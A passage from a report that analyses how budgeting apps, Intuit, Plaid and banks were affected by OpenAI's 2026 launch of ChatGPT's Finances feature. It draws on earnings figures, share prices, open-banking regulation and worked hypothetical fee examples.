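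*Edward Jones takes minority stake in personal finance app Quicken* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the financial advice firm invested to bring Quicken's budgeting tools to its more than 20,000 advisers. The announcement came only 41 days after OpenAI's May 15 launch, so the talks may well have begun before it. An announcement date after May 15 is therefore weak evidence that a company was responding to OpenAI. The deal also moves Quicken toward human advisers rather than chatbots.

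Rowan launched 102 days after Finances. A team could build a simple assistant in that time, but Rowan cancels subscriptions and negotiates bills by text message, which would probably take longer to build, even starting from Rocket Money's existing cancellation service. Rowan also launched on the same day that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a browser that can act on websites. Neither launch can have been a response to the other, so companies can reach similar ideas separately.

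Executives' public comments don't settle the question either. Aaron Dignan, who leads Rocket Money's work on AI agents, said Rowan "wasn't possible even 12 months ago", crediting better AI models rather than a new competitor. Chase Adams, who leads its AI engineering, talked about combining flexible agents with strict code. Neither mentioned ChatGPT in the launch announcement. Devereux, Rocket Money's director of copy, came closer to naming a competitor, writing that other AI tools can talk about money while Rowan takes action.

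When Monarch reopened the connector, it said of ChatGPT and Claude, "They're smart, but they only know what you tell them." This was already out of date for ChatGPT, since even free users in the United States could link their banks by then. Monarch named spreadsheets, pasted numbers and generic answers as the usual alternatives to its connector, but left out the most obvious one, ChatGPT's Finances feature. The omission may be ordinary marketing, but it suggests that Monarch would rather present ChatGPT as a partner than as a rival.

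Copilot Money's sponsored post does not quote any executives or mention ChatGPT. It is unclear what the leaders of YNAB and Quicken think of OpenAI's move.

The strongest evidence that budgeting apps responded to ChatGPT is the many AI features they released between late August and November, after Finances had reached Plus users. But every company also gained access to cheaper and more capable models during that period, so many of these features might have appeared anyway. Monarch publishes its product roadmap and lets customers vote on it. Copies saved before May 15 could show whether the savings suggestions and the connector were already on the roadmap.

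## What happened to Intuit and other listed fintech companies?

Intuit's share price roughly halved between the start of 2026 and mid-November, but much of that fall came before anyone could link a bank account to ChatGPT. Intuit gave a clearer sign of trouble on November 19, almost seven weeks after Finances became free, when it cut its growth forecast for Credit Karma from 11–13% to 3–7%. AI may well be part of the reason, but it is much less certain that Finances is, because people can ask ChatGPT to recommend a credit card without linking any accounts.

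### The deal between Intuit and OpenAI

Intuit is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. In November 2025, six months before Finances launched, the companies announced a multiyear partnership. Intuit would offer its apps inside ChatGPT and pay to use OpenAI's models in products such as TurboTax.

Reports differ on how much Intuit will pay OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described a "$100M+ agreement". Bloomberg's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025) reported that Intuit would spend more than $100 million over the multiyear contract, and Estrada (2025) gave the same value for the contract. But Bramwell (2025) wrote in *Intuit Reaches Multiyear Deal with OpenAI* that Intuit would pay more than $100 million every year. The figure is more likely the total, since that fits OpenAI's wording. Intuit can easily afford either amount, because $100 million a year would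 be about 0.5% of its annual revenue.

Intuit says its TurboTax, Credit Karma, QuickBooks and Mailchimp apps are now live for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States. These apps are separate from Finances, which still lacks the card applications and tax appointments that OpenAI described in May.

Constellation Research's *Intuit, OpenAI forge integration pact* argues that both companies gain, because Intuit can reach ChatGPT's 800 million users and OpenAI can reach Intuit's 100 million. The 800 million figure exaggerates the benefit to Intuit, since its apps work only in the United States and most Americans who use ChatGPT are not looking for a loan or a tax preparer at any given time.

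### The May results and job cuts

Intuit reported its results for February through April on May 20, five days after OpenAI launched Finances. Revenue rose 10% to $8.6 billion, and adjusted earnings per share also rose 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Intuit also announced plans to cut about 17% of its staff, or roughly 3,000 people. Bloomberg's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* (2026) reported that its shares had their worst fall in more than two decades the next day.

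ChatGPT's Finances feature can't explain those results, because it launched two weeks after the quarter ended. The main disappointment was TurboTax, and most Americans had already filed their taxes before the launch. Intuit had lost some of its better do-it-yourself tax customers to cheaper providers, according to TIKR's *What Intuit's Q4 Earnings Call Reveals*.

The loss looks larger in Intuit's full-year figures. TurboTax Live, in which a tax expert helps with or prepares the return, grew 37% in the fiscal year to July and brought in 53% of TurboTax's revenue, according to Pulse 2.0's *Intuit*. In May, Intuit (2026) expected TurboTax as a whole to grow about 7%. If it did, revenue from the rest of TurboTax, which comes mostly from people who prepare their own returns, fell by about 14%. Intuit didn't lose all of those customers, because some will have moved up to Live.

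The job cuts are also poor evidence of competition from ChatGPT. A company would need far longer than five days to plan 3,000 layoffs. Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said, "This is not an AI layoff," according to Parameter, and described the cuts as a way to run the company more efficiently. AI still influenced the decision, since Intuit wanted to save money while it invested in AI products.

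Intuit's chief financial officer, Sandeep Aujla, argued that generic AI agents can't match models built on decades of data from tax filers and businesses, according to *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook*. This is a reasonable defense of TurboTax, because a wrong answer can lead to a tax bill and somebody still has to file the return. It is weaker for Credit Karma, because knowing who gets approved for which card doesn't help Intuit if people ask ChatGPT instead.

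### Credit Karma's slowdown

Credit Karma was one of Intuit's fastest-growing businesses when Finances launched. Its growth has since slowed, and Intuit expects it to be much slower in fiscal 2027, which began on August 1, 2026.

| Credit Karma revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, as forecast on May 20 | About 19% |
| Fiscal 2026, actual | 20% |
| May–July 2026, actual | 16% |
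| Fiscal 2027, as forecast in August | 11–13% |
| Fiscal 2027, as forecast in November | 3–7% |

24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026) reports that Intuit grew 16% in the quarter. Growth was still healthy even though ChatGPT Plus users got Finances in the middle of that quarter.

In August, Intuit forecast that its total revenue would grow 9% to 10% in fiscal 2027, down from 14% in fiscal 2026. Babu and Mehraj reported that Intuit blamed Mailchimp, its declining desktop software and lower revenue per TurboTax customer. CFO Dive reported that Aujla also named Credit Karma as a main cause.

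Goodarzi presented the slowdown as a choice, telling investors, "We are creating the pressure." Estrada's (2026) *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue* reports that Aujla called it a "reset to reaccelerate". But Goodarzi also said on the same earnings call that key parts of the business needed to win new customers faster, according to StatementDog's transcript, *直覺電腦 (INTU) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A company that changes its pricing after losing customers to cheaper rivals is under some pressure, even if it chooses when to respond.

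Intuit lowered its full-year forecast in November, even though revenue for August through October rose 12% to $4.35 billion, more than analysts had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *財務軟體巨頭下修營收財測 股價重挫13%血流成河* (2026) attributed the entire reduction to Credit Karma.

Intuit's own numbers support this. In August, Intuit forecast Credit Karma revenue of $2.92 billion to $2.97 billion, which implies about $2.63 billion in fiscal 2026. Growth of 3% to 7% from that fiscal 2026 figure would produce $2.71 billion to $2.81 billion, roughly $160 million to $210 million less than Intuit had expected. The company-wide forecast fell by almost the same amount, $147 million to $198 million, to the range that SmartArena's *Intuit zvýšil štvrťročné tržby o 12 % a dohodol predaj Mailchimpu* (2026) reports. Intuit's expectations for its other businesses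 had therefore hardly changed.

Intuit also agreed in November to sell Mailchimp for about $3.68 billion, less than a third of the $12 billion it paid in 2021. The new forecast doesn't include that sale, so the sale can't explain the cut.

### Did ChatGPT cause the slowdown?

There are good reasons to suspect that AI assistants contributed. Credit Karma depends on referral fees, and comparing financial products is one of the most common ways people use AI to manage money. Goodarzi, Intuit's chief executive, said that AI tools and agents were becoming a new gateway for discovery, much as search engines and app stores once had, according to 商傳媒. He didn't say how many customers Credit Karma had lost to AI assistants.

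The timing fits Finances less well. Credit Karma grew 20% in fiscal 2026. In August, Intuit forecast that growth would slow to about 12%, and in November it lowered the forecast to about 5%. So Intuit had forecast just over half of the expected slowdown five weeks before free users could link their accounts. Finances could still have contributed to the rest.

Some of the slowdown is also normal. Revenue in the part of Intuit that includes Credit Karma and TurboTax grew 21% from August through October 2025 (Intuit, 2025), and growing as quickly again is difficult from a higher starting point. That might explain a gradual slowdown, but not why Intuit cut its forecast so sharply in three months.

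Weaker lending is a more serious alternative explanation. If banks become more cautious, they may approve fewer applicants or pay Credit Karma less for each one, so it can earn less even if it has as many visitors as before. Paul Gu, the chief executive of Upstart, which matches borrowers with lenders, said in November that the economy was putting pressure on Upstart's near-term outlook. But Upstart's lending had grown 44% to $4.1 billion in its latest quarter, so lenders were still looking for customers.

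Credit Karma's traffic would help separate these explanations. Suppose it had 10 million monthly visitors who each brought in $20 a year, and its revenue then fell 10%. If visitors had dropped to 9 million, people might be going to ChatGPT instead. If there were still 10 million but each brought in only $18, lenders would be the more likely cause. Even a drop in visitors wouldn't show that Finances was responsible, since ordinary ChatGPT conversations and AI answers in search engines could also keep people from visiting.

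QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting software for businesses, provides a rough comparison because Finances doesn't do business bookkeeping. Revenue from QuickBooks's online accounting product grew 19% in August through October, partly because of higher prices. This growth is consistent with ChatGPT hurting only Intuit's consumer products, but also with weak consumer lending.

One investor's reaction, *Intuit* (Librarian Capital, 2026), was subtitled "AI Comes for Credit Karma, But Don't Join the Panic". The claim about Credit Karma goes beyond the evidence, but the advice not to panic is easier to defend, because Credit Karma brings in only about an eighth of Intuit's revenue and Intuit still expects it to grow.

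### Intuit's share price

Intuit's shares began falling long before Finances launched. Trefis' *Intuit Stock Dropped -40%, Here's Why* (2026) reports that they lost 35% between late November 2025 and late February 2026, and attributes the drop to slower expected growth and continuing problems at Mailchimp. Most of the decline came from investors paying less for each dollar of Intuit's profit.

Intuit's shares were down 48% for the year by November 17, two days before the company cut its Credit Karma forecast, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Intuit büßt 5,67 % ein* (2026). That implies they started the year at a little over $600.

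| Date in 2026 | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | $383.93 | Finances had been out for five days; Intuit reported results that evening |
| Late August | $357 | Intuit had forecast slower growth for fiscal 2027 |
| October 15, shortly after trading opened | $326.18 | Free users had been getting Finances for 13 days |
| November 17 | $321.10 | Several large software companies' shares had fallen that day |

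By the close on May 20, the shares had therefore already lost about 40% since the start of the year. They fell sharply the next day but then regained some of that loss. TIKR reports that the $357 close in August came after a 3.37% drop, so the price before that drop was about $369, 4% below its level before the May results. If investors thought in June that giving Finances to Plus users would badly damage Intuit, that didn't stop the shares from recovering.

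The shares fell again after the November forecast. Librarian Capital's newsletter reported a 10% drop and 商傳媒 reported 13%, probably because the newsletter was published before the next day's trading began. The forecast cut Intuit's expected revenue for the year by less than 1%, so investors must have been reacting mainly to what it implied about later years. They may have feared that AI would keep taking business from Credit Karma and perhaps start taking it from TurboTax.

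That fear hurts Intuit because a lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares or buy other companies. But the fear is a forecast, and investors can be wrong about which companies a new technology will hurt.

### Measuring the effect of a launch on a share price

Economists usually measure how a piece of news affected a share by calculating its abnormal return, which is the part of the price move that the movement of the wider market does not explain. The usual formula is:

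**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β (beta) is how much the share price normally moves when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. An analyst estimates both from several months of daily prices before the news, then adds up the abnormal returns for the days around it.

Intuit's shares fell 3.95% on May 20, according to Parameter. If β was 1.2, α was zero and the market fell 1% that day, Intuit's expected return would have been −1.2% and its abnormal return −2.75%. If the market had risen 1% instead, the abnormal return would have been −5.15%. We need the market's return and an estimate of β to tell how unusual the fall was.

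The four prices in the table are too few to calculate an abnormal return for any of the launch dates. That calculation would require daily prices for Intuit and a market index for months before May 15, June 25 and October 2. Even with those prices, several problems would remain.

The earlier decline makes a normal return hard to define. A 35% fall over three months is an average loss of about 0.7% per trading day. If an analyst estimates α from those months and the wider market was flat, a further 0.7% loss each day counts as normal. A fall of almost 3% over the four trading days from May 15 to May 20 would then count as no reaction. Without α, the same fall looks like a response to Finances. Neither choice is clearly right, because nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

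Only those four trading days are useful to study, because Intuit then reported its results. Including May 21 would attribute the stock's worst fall since 2003 to OpenAI, when investors had just learned about TurboTax's disappointing sales and 3,000 job cuts. Even May 20 is doubtful, since investors often trade in the hours before a company reports.

Four days may also be too short to detect a moderate effect. If Intuit's shares typically move 2.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, those movements would add up to about 5% over four days. The total abnormal return would then have to be around 10% to stand out clearly, so Finances could have reduced Intuit's value by 6% without anyone being able to show it. The June expansion has the same problem because it has no single date.

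October 2 is the best date for a test, since Intuit didn't report results for almost seven weeks after that. But after the June expansion, investors may have expected Finances to reach free users eventually. If Intuit's share price already reflected that expectation, the abnormal return on October 2 could be close to zero even if the free version seriously harmed Credit Karma.

The choice of market index matters too. On November 17, Intuit fell 7.1%, while Salesforce fell 9.6%, C3.ai 6.9% and ServiceNow 6.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St. None of the other three sells a budgeting tool. Intuit's fall might look like bad news about Intuit when compared with a broad index of American shares, but it was similar to theirs. The three were among the day's biggest losers, so they aren't a fair sample of software companies, but they show how easily an industry-wide sell-off can look like a reaction to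 one company's news.

Finances was both good and bad news for Intuit, because the company was OpenAI's partner as well as its rival. Investors could reasonably have bought or sold the shares on the same announcement, so an abnormal return would measure only the net effect of their opposing views.

### Upstart, NerdWallet and the rest

A company's share price can fall even while its business is growing, as Upstart's did. Its shares closed at $19.09 on November 16, their lowest in a year, even though its lending had grown 44%. The shares had been falling for most of the year, which Gu attributed to the economy. Fintech shares had no uniform reaction to AI that week. The next day, Intuit fell with other software companies, while Bill Holdings, which makes payment software for small businesses, rose 13.2%.

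Other listed fintech companies face different amounts of competition from Finances. The table compares what each company sells with what ChatGPT offers, but doesn't estimate how much business the company has lost.

| Company | Main source of income | Where ChatGPT competes | What else could explain a bad quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NerdWallet | Referral fees | Comparing cards and loans | Less traffic from search engines, or lenders spending less |
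| Rocket Companies | Mortgages | Rocket Money's dashboard | Mortgage rates and home sales |
| SoFi | Loans and banking | Tracking accounts | Interest rates and unpaid loans |
| Robinhood | Trading and interest | Tracking a portfolio | Customers trading less |
| Chime | Card fees | Tracking spending | Customers spending less |

NerdWallet would be the most informative company to compare with Credit Karma. Both earn referral fees, but Credit Karma's owner, Intuit, has a partnership with OpenAI that might offset some of its losses. If NerdWallet's revenue growth slowed as sharply as Credit Karma's while lenders kept their advertising budgets steady, that would strengthen the case that AI assistants are taking over product comparison. If NerdWallet grew normally, the problem would more likely be specific to Credit Karma.

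SoFi, Robinhood and Chime have much less to lose directly. Finances is read-only, so someone who starts using its dashboard still needs a lender, a broker and a bank. Job cuts or a fall in the share price at any of these companies would be weak evidence of harm from ChatGPT unless the company also reported losing customers to it. Intuit's layoffs, for example, came within a week of the launch but had other causes.

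### Which companies could gain?

Intuit could win back some of Credit Karma's lost growth through ChatGPT. At the midpoint of its forecasts, Intuit now expects about $185 million less from Credit Karma this year than it did in August. If lenders paid Intuit $100 for each customer who got a card or loan through ChatGPT, it would need about 1.85 million such customers a year to make up the difference, or roughly one in 20 of the estimated 40 million Americans who manage money with ChatGPT. The real number would be higher, because customers who would otherwise have applied on Credit Karma's own site wouldn't count and OpenAI might want a share of each fee.

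Lenders could also gain. 24/7 Wall St. lists Intuit as a partner of Upstart, so Upstart might receive more loan applications if Credit Karma found more borrowers through ChatGPT. London-listed Experian supplies the credit scores in Finances, which can make it known to people who have never visited its site. But Experian also runs a marketplace for cards and loans, which could lose visitors if people can see their Experian score in ChatGPT.

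Intuit's position is less secure than Experian's. ChatGPT needs a credit bureau to supply a credit report, and only three large ones operate in the United States, but many companies can recommend a credit card, including OpenAI itself.

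## What do Plaid and the banks gain or lose?

Plaid will probably gain from Finances even if ChatGPT takes customers from budgeting apps, because Plaid sells account connections to both. It also sells them to Anthropic for Claude. Some banks can now charge for data they used to give away, but the fees could be small compared with what the banks would lose if customers moved their savings on ChatGPT's advice.

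### How Plaid makes money

Plaid charges mostly by use. Sacra's *Plaid* lists a fee for each account a user connects, a fee for data requests, and subscriptions for certain products, including those that supply investment and debt data. Finances displays both kinds of data, so OpenAI presumably pays for those products, unless it negotiated a simpler price. Because Finances keeps updating, it should give Plaid steadier income than a company that only needs to verify an account number, which may use Plaid once per customer.

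Plaid's annual recurring revenue reached an estimated $546 million in 2025, up 40% from $390 million a year earlier (Asplund, 2026, *Plaid at $546M ARR growing 40% YoY*). Connections still supply most of the revenue, while newer services such as fraud checks and payments bring in about a fifth. Sacra also reports that Plaid was profitable in 2025 on an adjusted basis. Finances didn't exist yet, so it can't have contributed to this growth.

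In February 2026, Plaid let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $8 billion, 31% more than in April 2025 but well below the 2021 peak of $13.4 billion (Rider, *Fintech Plaid Completes Tender Offer At $8B Valuation*). Stock Analysis' *Plaid Stock* (2026) put the implied value at $8.45 billion on December 3, with the estimated share price down about 6% since the start of the year. Share prices for private companies are rough estimates, and other fintech shares also fell in 2026, but there is no sign that investors see the OpenAI partnership as a windfall.

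Plaid can earn from a household's connections through either Monarch or OpenAI. In a hypothetical example, Monarch pays Plaid $6 a year for those connections, and OpenAI pays $3 because it is a bigger buyer.

| What the household does | Plaid's yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Uses only Monarch | $6 |
| Adds ChatGPT and keeps Monarch | $9 |
| Replaces Monarch with ChatGPT | $3 |
| Links accounts for the first time, through ChatGPT | $3 |

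At these prices, Plaid breaks even if it gains one new household for each one that leaves Monarch. It would very likely gain more than it lost, since far more people use ChatGPT than have ever paid for a budgeting app. If 12 million Americans linked their accounts, the rough estimate based on Credit One Bank's survey, OpenAI would pay Plaid $36 million a year, about 7% of Plaid's 2025 revenue.

### What Plaid has said about OpenAI

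Plaid and OpenAI have not announced the price or length of their agreement, or whether it is exclusive. Plaid is free to supply other AI companies, since it also supplies Anthropic, but it is unclear whether OpenAI has promised to get its bank data only from Plaid.

Robinson, Plaid's chief technology officer, used the launch mainly to advertise to other developers, telling them that "the opportunity is yours to build". Robinson also left open whether people would end up managing money in chatbots or in apps, but Plaid gets paid in both cases.

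Plaid was already selling to AI companies before Finances. They made up 20% of its new customers in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Plaid Completes Employee Tender Offer at $8 Billion Valuation*. The figure counts companies rather than revenue, and many of them may be start-ups that pay Plaid very little.

### Could OpenAI become too powerful a customer?

If most people managed their money through two or three AI assistants, Plaid would have a few very large customers instead of thousands of small ones. Each large customer could demand a discount that Monarch could not get. In the example above, if OpenAI bargained the price down from $3 to $1, Plaid would earn $12 million a year instead of $36 million for the same work.

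Relying on big customers has already hurt Plaid. Asplund reports that growth in its main business slowed to 12% as consumer fintech companies contracted or slowed between 2021 and 2023. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Adds Plaid to Growing Roster of Private Company Research*, JPMorgan research analyst Hacunda listed customer concentration and bank fees among the main risks to Plaid's growth. JPMorgan knew about the second risk directly because it was planning to charge those fees itself.

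OpenAI could also sign contracts with the largest banks and use Plaid only for the rest. It already gets credit reports through a separate connection to Experian. *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), from the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, reports that other companies sign data agreements directly with banks. If five banks held half of the accounts that ChatGPT users linked, contracts with those five would halve the number of accounts for which OpenAI needed Plaid.

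There is no public sign that OpenAI is building its own connections to banks. It would have to negotiate with each bank over security, liability and fees, and then fix the connection whenever it broke. But OpenAI could use the threat to get a lower price from Plaid, even if it never carried it out.

Plaid's best protection is its network of 12,000 institutions, which would take years to copy. Its software for interpreting transactions is a weaker defense. Robinson says that Plaid's own AI model can identify the merchant from a cryptic bank description and that it classifies income 48% more accurately, presumably compared with Plaid's earlier system. That is valuable to a small app, but OpenAI could probably build something similar.

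### The Section 1033 rule

Whether Plaid has to pay banks for data depends partly on a federal rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote in 2024 but cannot enforce. The rule was meant to put into practice Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, which gives Americans a right to their financial data. It required banks to share balances, transactions and upcoming bills with any company the customer authorized, without charging fees.

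| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The CFPB finalized the rule, and trade groups sued the same day |
| August 2025 | The CFPB reopened the rule and asked whether banks should be able to charge |
| October 29, 2025 | A federal court in Kentucky suspended the deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule |
| March 30, 2026 | An appeals court paused the case while the CFPB wrote a replacement |
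| April 1, 2026 | The original deadline for the largest banks passed without effect |
| August 6, 2026 | The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review |

Most of these dates come from Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), which reported in October that the proposal was still under review. Reviews normally take up to 90 days, a period that ended in early November, but they can run longer. The public then usually gets 60 days to comment, so a final rule is unlikely before 2027.

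The new text is secret until the review ends, but Consumer Finance Monitor reported in June that the CFPB intended to let banks charge for requests after a certain number of free ones. An app's bill would depend heavily on that number and on how often the app updated. If a bank had to provide 30 free requests a month per account, an app that updated once a day would pay nothing in a 30-day month, while one that updated four times a day would pay for 90 of its 120 requests.

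A compromise may not end the dispute, because experts expect either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on how the fees work (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

Who counts as a consumer's representative could matter more to OpenAI than fees, which get most of the attention. The CFPB asked about both in *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the notice that reopened the rule. If the new rule recognized only companies with a legal duty to put the customer first, ChatGPT would have no right to the data, because OpenAI says it is not a fiduciary. A bank could still share the data under a contract, but on the bank's terms.

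The 2024 rule would also have required companies that receive data to make disclosures to customers and limit their use of the data for other purposes. Those limits, now on hold along with the ban on fees, would have addressed some of the complaints about what OpenAI might do with bank records. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Kentucky order binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can still enforce the rule.

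Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered everything in Finances. It applied to credit cards and accounts such as checking and savings, but not to mortgages or student loans.

New York lawmakers have proposed broader bills that would ban data fees and cover all consumer financial products as well as small business accounts. The bills were still in committee as of October. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would protect a much older method, in which a company logs in with the customer's username and password and copies the data off the page. If it passed, aggregators might return to this less secure method when banks charged too much for the official connection.

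### What JPMorgan charges

In July 2025, without waiting for the new rule, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, sent aggregators price lists that would have cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). The prices were higher for companies that used the data for payments, so a read-only service like Finances would presumably have been in a cheaper group.

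Plaid alone might have paid JPMorgan $300 million a year, according to a CNBC estimate cited in EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's data-sharing deal with Plaid legitimizes fee model*. That is more than half of Plaid's estimated revenue for 2025.

JPMorgan argued that the requests were overloading its systems. It received 1.89 billion in June 2025, according to EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan's 'open banking' fees are playing out*. That is about 21 requests for each of its 91 million consumer accounts (Fortune, 2025), and many more for each linked account. Most of the requests came from aggregators' own software rather than from customers making transactions, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025).

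Steve Boms, who runs a fintech trade group, called the fees "unlawful tolls on consumers and competition," Banking Dive reported. Some charge seems fair, since handling billions of requests costs money. But JPMorgan has publicly justified its fees by the volume of requests, and without knowing what each request costs the bank, outsiders can't tell how much of the price goes beyond covering costs.

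The two sides settled quickly. JPMorganChase (2025) announced a renewed agreement with Plaid on September 16 that "includes a pricing structure". Both companies confirmed that Plaid would pay but kept the amount private, according to Bloomberg's *Plaid to Pay JPMorgan for Customer Data Amid Industry Feud* (2025). By November 2025, JPMorgan had signed similar contracts with three other aggregators. The four contracts covered more than 95% of the data requests JPMorgan received and set lower prices than it had first asked for.

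So far, Plaid appears to be bearing the cost. Finovate's *JPMorgan's Data Access Agreement* describes Plaid as paying the bank on its clients' behalf, and EMARKETER reports that Plaid's customers were not expected to face new fees. Whether Plaid can keep absorbing fees, even discounted ones like JPMorgan's, depends on how many other banks charge them. According to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025), policy analyst Justin Schardin expected the deal to make other banks and aggregators more willing to accept paid access.

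### What a fee would do to a paid app and a free assistant

The fees in this example are invented because the real ones are confidential. Each household links four accounts, every bank charges the same yearly fee per account, and Plaid passes on the full fee. The app charges $100 a year, and the free assistant has 12 million linked households.

| Bank fee per account | Cost per household | Share of the app's $100 | Free assistant's total bill |
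|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $1 | 1% | $12 million |
| $1 | $4 | 4% | $48 million |
| $3 | $12 | 12% | $144 million |

The top fee isn't absurd, because if CNBC's $300 million figure was right, JPMorgan's original prices averaged at least $3.30 per account, even if all 91 million of its consumer accounts were linked through Plaid.

The paid app could afford any of these fees. At $1 per account, it could raise its price to $104 and lose few customers. The free assistant has no price it could raise to cover the fees. A $4 cost per household also exceeds the $2 to $3 per user that Mint reportedly earned, so a free app with Mint's income per user would lose money on data alone.

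Inactive users make this worse for the free service. A Monarch subscriber who stops opening the app still pays until the subscription ends. If only a quarter of the households linked to the assistant used it regularly, the $4 per linked household would become $16 per active household. OpenAI could cut the bill by updating accounts less often, or only when someone opens Finances, but then its alerts and balances would be less useful.

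OpenAI has other ways to cover the cost. At $1 per account, it would need 200,000 free users to upgrade to Plus for a year, or about 1.7% of the 12 million. That ignores the cost of running the AI model, but it is a much easier target than Mint had. Tearsheet's *OpenAI and Plaid take another shot at personal finance* suggests that OpenAI's scale and Plaid's reach may finally give free money tools a sound basis. Scale helps lower the price OpenAI pays for each connection, but with a fee per account, the total still grows with every user.

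Plaid's margins would shrink if it couldn't pass the banks' fees on to OpenAI. For example, if OpenAI paid Plaid $3 a year for each household and the banks charged Plaid $4, Plaid would lose $1 a year per household, and its total loss would grow as more households signed up.

Monarch is less exposed to any one supplier because it uses three aggregators, which together reach more than 13,000 institutions, according to Sacra. If Plaid raised its prices or had a dispute with a bank, Monarch could move many of its Plaid-linked accounts to another aggregator. OpenAI lists no second supplier of bank data for Finances, so its users would have to wait for a fix. Monarch would still be exposed if a bank charged all three aggregators.

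### How banks have responded to ChatGPT

There is little public evidence of banks warning customers against Finances or blocking it. Quartz listed Chase, Capital One and American Express among the institutions available on the first day. Their inclusion doesn't mean they endorsed Finances, because Plaid already had connections to them.

Blocking ChatGPT would be especially awkward for JPMorgan because it had promised eight months earlier to let customers access their data through Plaid. Any bank that blocked ChatGPT would also annoy customers who had linked their accounts, some of whom would probably paste their statements into ChatGPT anyway.

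American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* says the launch could affect banks' relationships with their customers. The most costly effect for banks would be on deposits. Banks profit from savings left in accounts that pay almost no interest, and an assistant that can see the balance can point out a better rate.

Consider a hypothetical bank where 5 million customers each link one account to ChatGPT. If the bank collects $1 a year per account, it earns $5 million a year. If 2% of those customers then each move $10,000 out of an account paying 0.5%, the bank loses $1 billion of deposits. Replacing that money at 3.5% would cost an extra $30 million a year, six times the fee income. A bank with high savings rates would instead gain deposits without paying for advertising.

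Banks can also offer their own assistants, as Bank of America has done with Erica since 2018. Banks start with more trust, as TD Bank's survey found, and their assistants can carry out a transfer as well as suggest one. But a bank has little reason to tell customers that a competitor pays more on savings.

Plaid also stands to earn from banks' assistants, which need data from other banks to advise customers on their whole finances. Plaid's launch post quoted Ariana-Michele Moore, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, who predicted that institutions using AI to equip consumers would "pull ahead" of the rest.

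## How do analysts read OpenAI's move into consumer finance?

Commentators suggest four main reasons for OpenAI's move: to replace budgeting apps, to prepare for referral fees or advertising, to keep people using ChatGPT, or to give fintech companies a new place to sell. The features OpenAI has released so far best fit the aim of keeping people using ChatGPT. The case for referral fees depends more on features that OpenAI has announced but not delivered.

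Independent financial analysts appear to have published little about OpenAI's motives. JPMorgan's research on Plaid and Librarian Capital's newsletter on Intuit are mainly about those companies rather than OpenAI. Most explanations come from trade journalists or from companies with something to sell.

### The steps that led to Finances

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | The head of Roi, an investing app, announces its sale to OpenAI |
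| November 2025 | OpenAI and Intuit announce their partnership |
| April 13, 2026 | The founder of Hiro announces its sale to OpenAI |
| May 15, 2026 | OpenAI releases Finances to Pro subscribers |
| September 10, 2026 | OpenAI presents a version of ChatGPT for financial firms |
| October 2, 2026 | OpenAI begins opening Finances to free users |

Roi let users see their investments in one place and ask a chatbot about them. Of its four staff, only the chief executive, Sujith Vishwajith, joined OpenAI, according to The Paypers (2025). The app closed on October 15. Engadget's *OpenAI acquires an AI-powered personal investing app* suggested that ChatGPT might one day offer customized financial advice, and ChatGPT did so seven months later.

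Hiro was closer to what OpenAI later launched. Users gave it details such as their salary, loans and usual spending, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Bolsters AI-Driven Financial Tools via Hiro Finance Acquisition* (2026). Hiro's founder, Ethan Bloch, had sold Digit, an automatic savings app, for more than $200 million. All of Hiro's roughly ten employees moved to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*. Hiro planned to close on April 20 and delete its users' data by May 13, two days before OpenAI launched Finances.

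A TechCrunch report, republished as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI has bought AI personal finance startup Hiro*, called the deal an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to get a company's staff. The term also fits OpenAI's purchase of Roi. OpenAI shut both apps, so it gained about 11 people and no continuing business. The companies didn't disclose the price of either deal, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI was willing to spend on consumer finance.

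Finances launched 32 days after the Hiro announcement, so OpenAI had almost certainly started work on it before Hiro's team arrived. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts* that OpenAI called the team's expertise useful but didn't say whether the team had built the whole feature.

In a section of its launch announcement titled "From answers to action", OpenAI said it wants to add card applications and tax appointments, which Finances still lacks. The Next Web wrote that the Intuit partnership would make ChatGPT "something closer to a financial services platform" if it reached the scale described.

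### What OpenAI has said about ads

OpenAI doesn't mention advertising in its launch announcement for Finances. It doesn't promise to keep ads out of conversations about linked accounts or say whether account data could affect which ads a user sees.

This became more important on October 2, when OpenAI let users of the Free and Go plans link their banks. It had already been testing ads on those plans. If a free user asks how to pay off $8,000 of card debt and then sees an ad for a personal loan, the ad could be based on the topic of the conversation or on the user's balance. Advertisers would pay more for ads targeted by balance, but the user couldn't tell which kind they were seeing.

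### Does OpenAI want to replace budgeting apps?

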